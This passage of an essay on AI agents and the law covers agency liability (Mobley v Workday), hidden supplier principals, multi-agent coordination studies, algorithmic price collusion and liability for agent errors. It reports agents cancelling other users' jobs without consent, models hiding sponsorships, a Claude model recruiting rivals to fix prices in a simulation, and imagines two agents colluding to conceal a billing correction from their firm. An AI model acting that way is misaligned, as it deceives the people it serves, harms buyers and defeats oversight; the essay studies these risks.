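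In the passage that Seyfarth discusses, Lin contrasted this with ordinary software such as spreadsheets and email systems. She accepted that these aren't agents, because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. An employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still decides whom to reject. If Mobley is right, an employer using Workday's tools may never look at the applicants they screen out.

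Lin referred to what Workday's tools do, but the agent is Workday itself, so the case doesn't depend on whether software can be an agent.

Workday then argued that, under California law, its liability as an agent had to depend on its customers' liability. Lin rejected this on 22 June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she relied on *Raines v U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the state's discrimination law regulates. So Workday can be sued in its own right, even though it may have been acting for the employers when it screened applicants.

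No court has found that Workday discriminated. The company calls the claims false and says its technology considers only job qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed others to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

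Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and that each decides whether to turn on the three disputed tools and how to configure them. Two companies built the tools and trained them on different data. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it was an agent, which in effect denies that one supplier's system is one agent.

The strength of this argument depends on how far each employer's settings, rather than the scoring model, determine who gets through. The more the outcome depends on a scoring model that is the same for every employer that turns it on, the more applicants to different employers have in common. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed tool and nearly 500 that hadn't. That gives some reason to doubt that the tools caused the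 rejections, but it doesn't settle whether a tool that did reject people was acting as the employer's agent.

### The supplier as a hidden principal

A supplier can also have its own interests in what an AI agent does for a customer. *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Their influence is persistent and extensive but hard to see, even while the agent is supposedly acting for the user. Lee thinks agency law can't yet deal with these companies properly, and wants to adapt the law's existing tools. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) had already used the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

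Cheong and colleagues call AI agency "polyadic", meaning that it involves many parties at once. Agency law can handle long chains of people, but it treats each link as one principal and one agent. They cite tests of 23 models in commercial settings, in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users.

Influence alone shouldn't make a supplier a principal, because an agent must also act on its principal's behalf. A supplier's safety rules don't change whom Mara's agent is acting for. But if the supplier takes a commission for steering her order, the agent is also acting for the supplier, and it seems fair to call the supplier a "hidden principal".

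Even then, the firm may not need a new legal category. If the supplier is the firm's agent, as Stanford Law School suggests it could be, section 8.02 already bars it from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the firm's purchase. The firm would only have to prove the commission. Lee's idea is more useful when one company trained the model, another built the product, and the company that took the money never dealt with the firm.

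Sometimes the user isn't a principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. If the agent is legally acting for anyone, it is acting for the airline, and the traveller is the third party, even if the agent is very helpful to them.

### Whose instructions come first

Some suppliers publish an order of priority for instructions. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes Anthropic, the operator (a business that builds something with Claude) and the user as Claude's principals. Claude should generally trust them in that order. An operator may restrict how Claude helps users, but may not turn Claude against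 their basic interests.

This ranking matches agency law except for the supplier's place at the top, which has no counterpart there. When Mara uses an agent that her firm has set up, the firm is the operator and Mara is the user. If the firm caps orders at $5,000, Mara shouldn't be able to persuade the agent to exceed the cap, just as she couldn't authorise a junior colleague to ignore it.

On the marketplace, the firm and the wholesaler are both users, and the marketplace is the operator. Under Anthropic's constitution, the operator largely decides how much authority each user has. The marketplace could therefore decide whose wishes prevail, and it may prefer the wholesaler, which pays it a fee on every sale. Section 8.06, by contrast, doesn't rank the two principals and requires the agent to deal fairly with both.

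Publishing the order helps Mara only so far. She can find out that the marketplace's instructions outrank hers, but not what those instructions are.

### The economics of common agency

Economists have studied agents with several principals for decades. In their 1986 article *Common Agency*, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston considered principals who separately offer rewards to one agent. The agent's choice affects all the principals, but they can't observe it directly. Bernheim and Whinston found that the agent generally makes a choice that is worse for the principals as a group than one they could have arranged together, although they get the agent to make it at the lowest possible total cost.

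Two manufacturers might sell through the same shop assistant. Each offers the assistant a bonus for selling its own products and ignores what the other manufacturer loses when the assistant gives those products more attention. Both might do better if they agreed on a single bonus scheme.

An AI agent has no use for a bonus, so a seller who wants to influence it would pay its supplier instead. In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, the shopper overpaid by $25 because of the supplier's arrangement with the seller. If the seller paid the supplier $10 for this, the shopper would gladly have paid the supplier $11 to prevent it. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals correctly anticipate one another's offers, but here the shopper doesn't know that the seller has made one.

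### One shared agent or one each

If divided loyalty were the only concern, every principal should have a separate agent. But separate agents have to coordinate, and they can be bad at it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each user had an agent. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings:

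- Researchers shared a budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each wanted a change merged before a release deadline, with limited capacity for testing.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine patients to make room.
- Groups ordered food or made bookings together, and one member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

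The table shows results for two Anthropic models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
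|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, the shared agent honoured the member's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Without messages, separate agents did even worse on the research budget, reaching only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, Opus 5's separate agents did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients.

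The separate agents failed in several ways. On the research budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, the agent that checked out had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the request arrived.

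Much of this was fixable. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed group orders, 46% succeeded without any changes, and 73% did when the system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, better instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score from 71% to 95%, well above the shared agent's, though the comparison is a little unfair because the shared agent didn't get the new instructions. On the research budget, teams of four or eight also beat the shared agent once they had an extra agent to lead them and rank the jobs by value.

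These results support using a shared agent when the principals have a common purpose or answer to someone who does. If two departments of Mara's firm share a budget, the firm may be happy for one agent to cancel her minor job and finish a colleague's urgent one. Paliskara and colleagues mostly scored the group's results and chose requests that left room for useful compromises.

In the packing contract, by contrast, the firm and the wholesaler together gain $8,000 whether the price is $44,000 or $52,000, so a score for the group would be the same at either price. Mara's firm should therefore use its own agent, one that favors the firm on price. The marketplace can still make both agents read each other's latest message before they commit to anything.

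## Agents that coordinate or collude

The wholesaler that sells packing materials to Mara's firm has one serious rival, Tarn. Each lets an AI agent set its prices, and the agents come from different suppliers. Over three months, both agents raise the price of a pallet of boxes from $120 to $150, although neither company's costs have changed. Mara's firm buys 400 pallets a year, so it will pay an extra $12,000.

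If managers from the two companies had agreed on $150, they would have committed a crime in many countries. If each had noticed the other's increases and decided to match them, they would probably have broken no law. Competition law is meant to make sellers decide their prices separately, but sellers can't be expected to ignore prices that everyone can see. The law therefore forbids agreements, which require at least two parties.

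### Agents of one firm

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The leading case on who can conspire is *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). A former manager of Regal Tube had started a competing business, and a jury found that Regal and its parent company, Copperweld, had conspired to obstruct it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise, so they can't conspire with each other under section 1.

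The Supreme Court didn't think this left a serious gap in the law. The authorities can examine a company's purchase of a competitor, and other provisions cover a single firm that tries to monopolise a market.

If the wholesaler has one AI agent pricing for its northern customers and another for its southern ones, the two agents can agree to charge $150. One manager could have set both prices, and dividing the job between two programs doesn't add a competitor. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English court used similar reasoning when it held that a director couldn't commit criminal conspiracy with a company that he alone ran.

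In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the opposite situation, in which separate businesses acted through one company. The league's teams had set up a joint company to license their trademarks, and it gave Reebok the exclusive right to make hats with their logos. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued. The league argued that the joint company and the teams were one entity.

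*American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that the Court asked whether the arrangement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking". It did, because each team was a separately owned business that could have licensed its own logo. A passage quoted in Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* describes the Saints and the Colts as potential competitors from a hat maker's point of view. The Court decided only that section 1 applied to the licence, not that the licence was illegal.

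So the wholesaler and Tarn couldn't avoid section 1 by forming a joint company to run one pricing agent for both, because that agent would still replace the decisions of two businesses that should be competing. If the wholesaler bought Tarn outright, the same agent could lawfully set both companies' prices, provided the authorities allowed the purchase.

### Trading with oneself

Investors treat each trade on a stock exchange as evidence of what somebody was willing to pay. In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are really the same party, so the price and volume are misleading. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids trades that don't change the real ownership of a security if their purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading.

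Suppose an investment fund's two AI agents trade the same 100 shares back and forth until each has sold them to the other five times. The exchange reports a volume of 1,000 shares, but the fund owns what it owned before. The fund would want a court to treat the agents as two parties here, though in a price-fixing case it would want the court to treat them as one.

The agents might also trade with each other by accident, because one's strategy involves selling while the other's involves buying. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has had a rule about this since 2014. It generally accepts such unintentional trades as genuine, but brokers must have procedures to prevent a pattern of them when the orders come from one algorithm or from related ones. FINRA presumes that two algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit of the broker's system of internal controls.

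This approach should suit AI agents because it depends on who supervises them, not on whether they use the same model. It also doesn't require proof of intent. If two of a broker's agents kept trading with each other because this improved some measure of their performance, it might be hard to prove that anyone meant to mislead the market, but the broker would still have to stop the pattern.

### A message to the travel agencies

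When agents work for competitors, a court must decide whether the competitors themselves have agreed. European law also forbids concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without making a definite agreement. The European Court of Justice considered how this applies to users of shared software in a 2016 case from Lithuania. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* contains the full judgment.

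Eturas ran a booking system that many travel agencies used on their websites. On 25 August 2009, its director emailed at least one agency, asking for a vote on whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 p.m., the system's administrator used its internal mailbox to tell at least two agencies that from 2 p.m. the system would automatically reduce any larger discount to 3%. Agencies could still give customers more, but only by taking extra technical steps.

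Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part and fined all of them except the one that had reported the practice. It reasoned that an agency that kept using the system without objecting could assume its competitors' discounts were capped too. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message.

The Court of Justice made the result depend on whether each agency knew of the message. One that did could be presumed to have taken part, because it had silently accepted a common plan. But the authority couldn't infer that every agency ought to have known about the message just because it was sent. It needed other consistent evidence, and each agency had to have a realistic chance to answer, for example by proving that it hadn't received or looked at the message.

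An agency that did know about the message could avoid liability by reporting the practice or publicly distancing itself from it. Since the agencies couldn't tell who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could be enough, as could evidence that the agency had consistently given discounts above 3%. Sulija Partners (2016), the law firm for the agency TopTravel, reported that the Lithuanian court later annulled TopTravel's fine because the director had objected and ended the contract with Eturas.

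If the agencies had used AI agents to manage their bookings, the agents would probably have opened the message within seconds. An agency could then say that no human had read the message, but not that it lay unread. The vendor's corrected invoice raises the same difficulty, but the agency's position is weaker here if its AI agent then changed the advertised discount to 3%. Changing discounts would be part of the agent's job, and an employee who did the same after reading the message would have brought the agency into the scheme.

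The agency could protect itself by having its agent pass any message about competitors' prices to a human. It could also tell the agent to object automatically, but an objection wouldn't be very convincing if the agent went on applying the cap.

### The adviser who worked on three bids

Six months after *Eturas*, the Court of Justice decided *VM Remonts*, a Latvian case about when a firm is responsible for what an outside provider does. Three companies had bid for a public contract. One prepared its own bid and sent it to an outside provider for legal help. Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016) describes how the provider used this bid to prepare the other two, making them 5% and 10% cheaper. The first company said it had not known about this.

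If an employee had done the same, the company would have been liable automatically. Steptoe's *We're Not Together* explains how the Court distinguished employees, who work under the company's direction and form part of it, from a provider that sells its services independently. *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet* (2015) had advised the Court to presume that the client was liable for a provider too, unless the client could produce evidence to the contrary, such as the precautions it had taken when choosing and supervising the provider.

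The Court rejected that presumption. As quoted by Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, it held that a client is liable for an independent provider's part in a concerted practice only in one of these situations:

- The provider was really acting under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew about the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them.
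- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The client isn't liable if the provider simply used its confidential information to help competitors without telling it.

Sanchez-Graells criticises the foreseeability ground. The Court took it from an earlier case in which a company had attended meetings with the other cartel members and so had a good basis for predicting what they would do. A client that has never met the others and doesn't know what its provider is doing has no such basis, so a court could only speculate about what the client should have foreseen.

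That criticism is persuasive when a firm hires a lawyer to help with a bid, but less so when it hires a company to set its prices with AI, knowing that the company does the same for its competitors. Researchers have published warnings about this arrangement for years. A firm that received such a warning and went ahead without asking how the company keeps its customers' prices separate might well have accepted the risk.

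The control ground is more likely to apply to an AI agent that the firm runs itself. If the wholesaler sets its agent's goals, gives it access to the price list and can stop it at any time, the agent resembles an employee much more than an independent business. The supplier might still be an independent provider, so a court could attribute the agent's actions to the wholesaler automatically while applying the stricter test to the supplier's own conduct.

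### Hotels with the same pricing software

American courts have been considering whether competitors agree with each other when they all buy the same pricing software. Lawyers compare the alleged conspiracy to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with customers as the spokes. To prove a price-fixing conspiracy among the customers, a plaintiff must also show a rim, meaning an agreement that connects them.

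In *Gibson v Cendyn*, hotel guests sued casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's software to recommend room prices. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired, and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together reduced competition. The judges held that buying the same software didn't in itself restrain competition for hotel rooms. The guests weren't claiming that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and the hotels remained free to reject its recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

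Guests of Atlantic City hotels have so far had more success with a case about the same company's software. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, let the guests continue their case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the trial judge had dismissed it because the complaint didn't allege that the hotels' confidential data went into a common pool. The appeals judges read the complaint differently, because it alleged that the software processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors'.

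The two appeals courts conflict less than A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* suggests when it describes their conclusions as opposite. According to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, *Cornish-Adebiyi* was the first appeal to directly consider what a plaintiff must allege to bring a hub-and-spoke claim about pricing algorithms. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide that question. So far, the Atlantic City guests have shown only that their claim is plausible enough to investigate.

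Pooling matters because a hotel that wanted to compete would normally refuse to show its bookings to its rivals' pricing adviser. If it hands them over knowing that its rivals are doing the same, it is easier to infer that the hotels all expect higher prices in return.

### The RealPage settlement

The US Department of Justice made a similar argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive data through the software and to use it to align their rents (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). A settlement filed in November 2025 treats two uses of that data differently.

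The settlement sets different rules for using RealPage's software and for training its models. When the software works out a rent for a particular flat, which the settlement calls runtime operation, it may use only the owner's private data and public data, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on competitors' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. It can't train its current models to distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data can't distinguish between areas within the country at all.

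Other terms cover who makes the decision. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the conditions individually. Any limit on how far the software can move a rent must be the same for increases and decreases. Otherwise, software that could raise a rent by 10% but cut it by only 2% could take a $1,000 rent to $1,078 after one full increase and one full cut.

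MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval of the settlement in May. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) had asked the government to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The question is fair because two landlords who never see each other's data could still get similar rents from one model that has learned to avoid price cuts. The settlement addresses a small part of this problem by forbidding competing properties from using the same substitute data when they have too little of their own.

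In July, the government proposed a settlement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. It defines a pricing product as any software or service that generates rents or recommendations for them. The definition excludes general spreadsheet software but doesn't mention general AI agents. If a Willow Bridge manager asked an agent what to charge for a flat, the agent would seem to meet the definition, and Willow Bridge would need the agent's supplier to certify that it complied with the settlement's rules on data.

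### California's law on common pricing algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB 325* amended the state's competition law, the Cartwright Act, with effect from January 2026. The Act now explicitly prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term broadly means a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price.

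Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) explains that an earlier draft would have banned algorithms that used competitors' private data, but the legislature dropped that idea. The final version therefore still requires an agreement. However, it is wider than the draft in one respect, because it has no exception for tools that use only public data (Alston & Bird, 2025).

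A separate clause forbids coercing another person into adopting the algorithm's price. It doesn't require an agreement, but the law doesn't define coercion. A supplier might be liable if it cut off customers for rejecting its recommendations, and perhaps also if its agent made rejecting them very tedious.

The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that a plaintiff under the Cartwright Act now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. This could help buyers when software raises prices, since they rarely know how the software works before a court orders the seller to hand over documents. It is uncertain whether federal courts will apply the easier standard to California claims, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic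 Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

### Two agents that never exchange a message

All of these rules are harder to apply to the wholesaler and Tarn, because nobody told their agents to cooperate. The agents come from different suppliers, see only public prices and have instructions to maximise profit.

They could still arrive at $150. Suppose each company earns $10,000 a week when both charge $120, and $15,000 when both charge $150. If one undercuts the other, it earns $22,000 a week until its rival responds, after which both go back to $120. Over five weeks, keeping the price at $150 earns $75,000. Undercutting earns $62,000 if the rival responds after one week, but $86,000 if it takes three. An agent that checks its rival's prices every hour makes undercutting unprofitable, and the rival's agent can learn this from experience.

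Economists call it tacit collusion when companies watch and match each other's prices without agreeing to. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful". The legal status of the agents makes no difference here, because two companies that do this through agents have not thereby made an agreement, whether the agents are tools or more like employees.

*Eturas* doesn't help Mara's firm, because nobody sent a message that the wholesalers could have silently accepted. *VM Remonts* doesn't help either, because it attributes a provider's concerted practice to its client but still requires a concerted practice. Unlike the software in the RealPage case, the agents pool no private data. If both suppliers built the agents on the same model, the firm might argue that they are a common algorithm under AB 325, but it would still have to show a conspiracy.

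The case would be different if the agents had exchanged emails. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote "We'll stay at $150 if you do", and Tarn's agent replied "Agreed". Section 1 forbids contracts in restraint of trade as well as conspiracies, and under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act two companies' programs can form a contract that no human knows about. If the companies rely on that rule when their agents buy boxes, they could hardly reject it when the agents fix the price of boxes. A civil court should therefore have little trouble finding an agreement. A criminal conviction would be harder to get, because American law requires proof of intent, and perhaps no human at either company had any.

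The law could also regulate the software directly. In a 2018 article, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties that support collusive prices, such as a tendency to punish a rival's price cut. An investigator can give a copy of a pricing agent a simulated price cut and see what it does, but can't replay a manager's decisions under different conditions. Such a ban avoids the question of whether anyone agreed. But it is hard to write a rule that catches the wholesaler's agent without also catching a shop that promises to match its competitors' prices.

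### Pricing experiments

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors provided much of the early evidence in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps score of how well each one works. Two such programs, each with a memory of only the previous round, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

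The researchers measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured:

(π − πᶜ) / (πᵐ − πᶜ)

where π is the average profit per firm, πᶜ is the profit under competition and πᵐ is the profit under monopoly. The result is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Two programs scored about 0.85 on average, three scored 0.64 and four scored 0.56.

The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The researchers therefore called the result collusion rather than a failure to find the best price.

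Language models can do something similar without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, the agents saw past prices and sales and their own earlier notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

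The agents settled on prices above the competitive level. They charged more when they were told not to undermine profitability than when they were told that a lower price usually sells more. Both instructions sound like ordinary business advice, and a manager who wrote the first would have no reason to think it might raise the market price. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' notes about avoiding price wars.

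Later studies gave agents more ways to cooperate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had language models act as sellers in simulated markets where buyers and sellers both make offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more readily than others. Supervision and pressure from a simulated boss also affected how much they colluded.

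In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to make money and, without anyone suggesting it, recruited its three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If the machines had belonged to real companies, the emails would have been much better evidence of an agreement than anything in the earlier experiments.

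In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can also stay above the competitive level even when neither seller's algorithm contains a threat and both are trying to maximise their own revenue. This is a problem for Harrington's proposal, because an investigator who tested such an algorithm for punishments wouldn't find any.

### Were the markets too simple?

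Critics point out that the experiments leave out much of what makes real cartels fail. Most have a few similar sellers, stable demand and no new competitors. A real wholesaler has hundreds of products, negotiates private discounts and may not know what its rivals' customers pay.

Another objection to the early work is that the programs learned too slowly. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on a strategy, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but then the program would face an unfamiliar rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that when programs trained this way met in a new setting, their collusion broke down and prices became competitive.

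The objection about speed doesn't apply to language models, because they have already learned about price wars in training. The objection about unfamiliar rivals is also weaker if many firms use the same few models, since an agent may then face a rival very similar to itself. But in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents serving different users often failed to coordinate even when they could communicate and had good reason to coordinate, so high prices are not inevitable.

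The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) used changes in each station's behaviour to infer when it had adopted pricing software. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. If the software had merely made each station more efficient, a station's margin should have risen even when it was the only one to adopt. But the study can't show what the programs were doing, and those programs were simpler than today's agents.

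For Mara's firm, these results make it plausible that the two agents reached $150 by tacit collusion, but they don't prove it, because higher demand could have had the same effect. The wholesaler could find out by rerunning its agent with Tarn's past prices changed, but under current law it has little reason to do so.

### Agents that cooperate against their principal

Two agents of the same firm can't conspire to fix prices, but they can work together against the firm. Suppose one agent prepares the $48,000 payment and another must approve it, and both have found the vendor's message correcting the bill to $38,000. The approving agent objects at first, but agrees when the preparing agent asks it to let the payment through so that they can finish the batch. In tests, language models have sometimes covered for one another in similar ways, including when nobody had told them to.

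This differs from an error both agents make by accident, because the approving agent noticed the problem. The firm's payment system will still record a proper approval from a separate account.

If two human clerks had done this for a bribe, the adverse-interest exception could keep their knowledge from counting as the firm's. That would make it harder for an outside auditor who had carelessly missed the fraud to argue that the firm had known about it.

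The exception fits the two AI agents badly because it depends on whom the clerks meant to serve. The agents weren't bribed, have no bank accounts and gain nothing that the law would recognise as a benefit. The agents' supplier probably gained nothing either. The vendor gained $10,000, but it had sent an honest correction and had nothing to do with the agents' decision.

A court that read the exception literally would therefore conclude that it didn't apply. If the court also treated the agents' knowledge as the firm's, it would find that the firm had knowingly overpaid by $10,000, even though the agents had kept the information from everyone who could have stopped the payment. The second agent, which the firm added for protection, would have weakened the firm's legal position by giving it another source of knowledge.

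The firm asked the agents to finish the payments, and an employee who cuts corners to meet a target is usually still acting for the employer. A court could still treat finishing the batch as the agents' own purpose.

A court would do better to ask whether the agents concealed the message from the people they should have told. This test preserves the main reason for the exception, which is that a firm can't expect to learn about wrongdoing from those who are hiding it. It also doesn't require the court to find a motive in a program. An outsider who relied on the agents in good faith could keep the protection the law already provides. The vendor wouldn't need that protection here, since it knew it was owed only $38,000.

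A firm can test for this kind of cooperation before it loses any money. It could give the approving agent 100 faulty payments to check without any contact with the preparing agent, then give it the same 100 in a fresh session with messages allowed. If the approving agent rejects 90 the first time and 65 the second, it let 25 more faults through when the agents could communicate. Some of that increase may come from honest persuasion by a preparing agent that was confident but mistaken. Whether or not the agents are colluding, the firm should block messages from the preparing agent to the approving one.

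## Who answers for an agent's errors

Mara's firm also pays bills for other businesses. A small theatre gives the firm $48,000 to pay a builder. Mara's AI agent copies the account number from the wrong invoice and sends the money to a stranger, who withdraws it and disappears. The builder still expects payment, and the theatre wants its money back.

The stranger legally owes the money, because people generally have to return what they receive by mistake, but the theatre is unlikely to recover it if nobody can find them. The theatre will therefore seek the money from Mara's firm or the agent's supplier. It has four main ways to do this, and each requires it to prove something different.

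### Vicarious liability

To hold the firm vicariously liable as an employer, the theatre would have to prove that someone at the firm was careless, that this person was an employee, and that the carelessness fell within the scope of employment, meaning it was part of doing the job.

If Mara approved the payment without looking at the account number, the theatre should succeed, because approving payments is her job and she did it badly. The firm would have a defence only if she had been pursuing her own ends. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket wasn't vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a grudge against it. American courts traditionally hold an employer liable during a detour, such as a delivery driver's stop for coffee, but not during a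 frolic, such as an afternoon spent driving to see a friend.

Suppose instead that Mara did everything the firm asked. Its procedure was to check one payment in ten, and this wasn't one of them. Then no employee has done anything wrong for the firm to answer for. If the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right that nobody is vicariously liable for software, the theatre has no vicarious liability claim.

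Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would close this gap by having the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write its summaries would answer for their mistakes, and Schneier sees no reason to excuse it for using a machine. A court that agreed would need to decide what counts as carelessness by a program, but it could ask whether a competent clerk would have made the same mistake. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, employees leave the scope of employment when they pursue a course of their own that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. This limit on the employer's liability would exclude very little for an AI agent, which has no personal motives, such as a grudge or a wish to visit a friend, to draw it away from its work.

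### The firm's own negligence

The firm may also have been careless itself in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. The theatre would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

The duty is fairly easy to prove, because the firm had agreed to look after the theatre's money. (Some American courts would still limit the theatre to a contract claim, since they don't let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for a purely financial loss.) An actor whom the theatre could no longer pay would have a much weaker claim against the firm.

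Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent sends one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account, and a phone call to confirm the number would always catch the error and costs $5 of someone's time. For a $48,000 payment, the expected loss is $24, so the firm should make the call. For a $900 payment it is 45 cents, and a reasonable firm could skip it. Judges rarely do the arithmetic, but they do consider how cheap a precaution was and how much was at stake.

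The theatre must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose it argues that Ines should have reviewed the payment, but the firm's records show that she catches only 40% of wrong account numbers. Her review probably wouldn't have saved the money, so the theatre could lose on this point. It would do better to argue that the firm should have made the phone call.

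### Product liability

The theatre could also sue the supplier. It would have to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of damage that product liability covers. It usually wouldn't need a contract with the supplier.

American courts have often doubted that software is a product, though this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed after a teenager who had used it died. If the agent is a product, in many states the theatre would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as one that compares each account number with the number on file. But the theatre would probably lose anyway, because American product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law.

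The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles the question about software. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive from 1985. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The main provisions for AI agents are:

- Software is a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers don't supply it commercially.
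- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release.
- While the product remains under its control, the manufacturer is responsible for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
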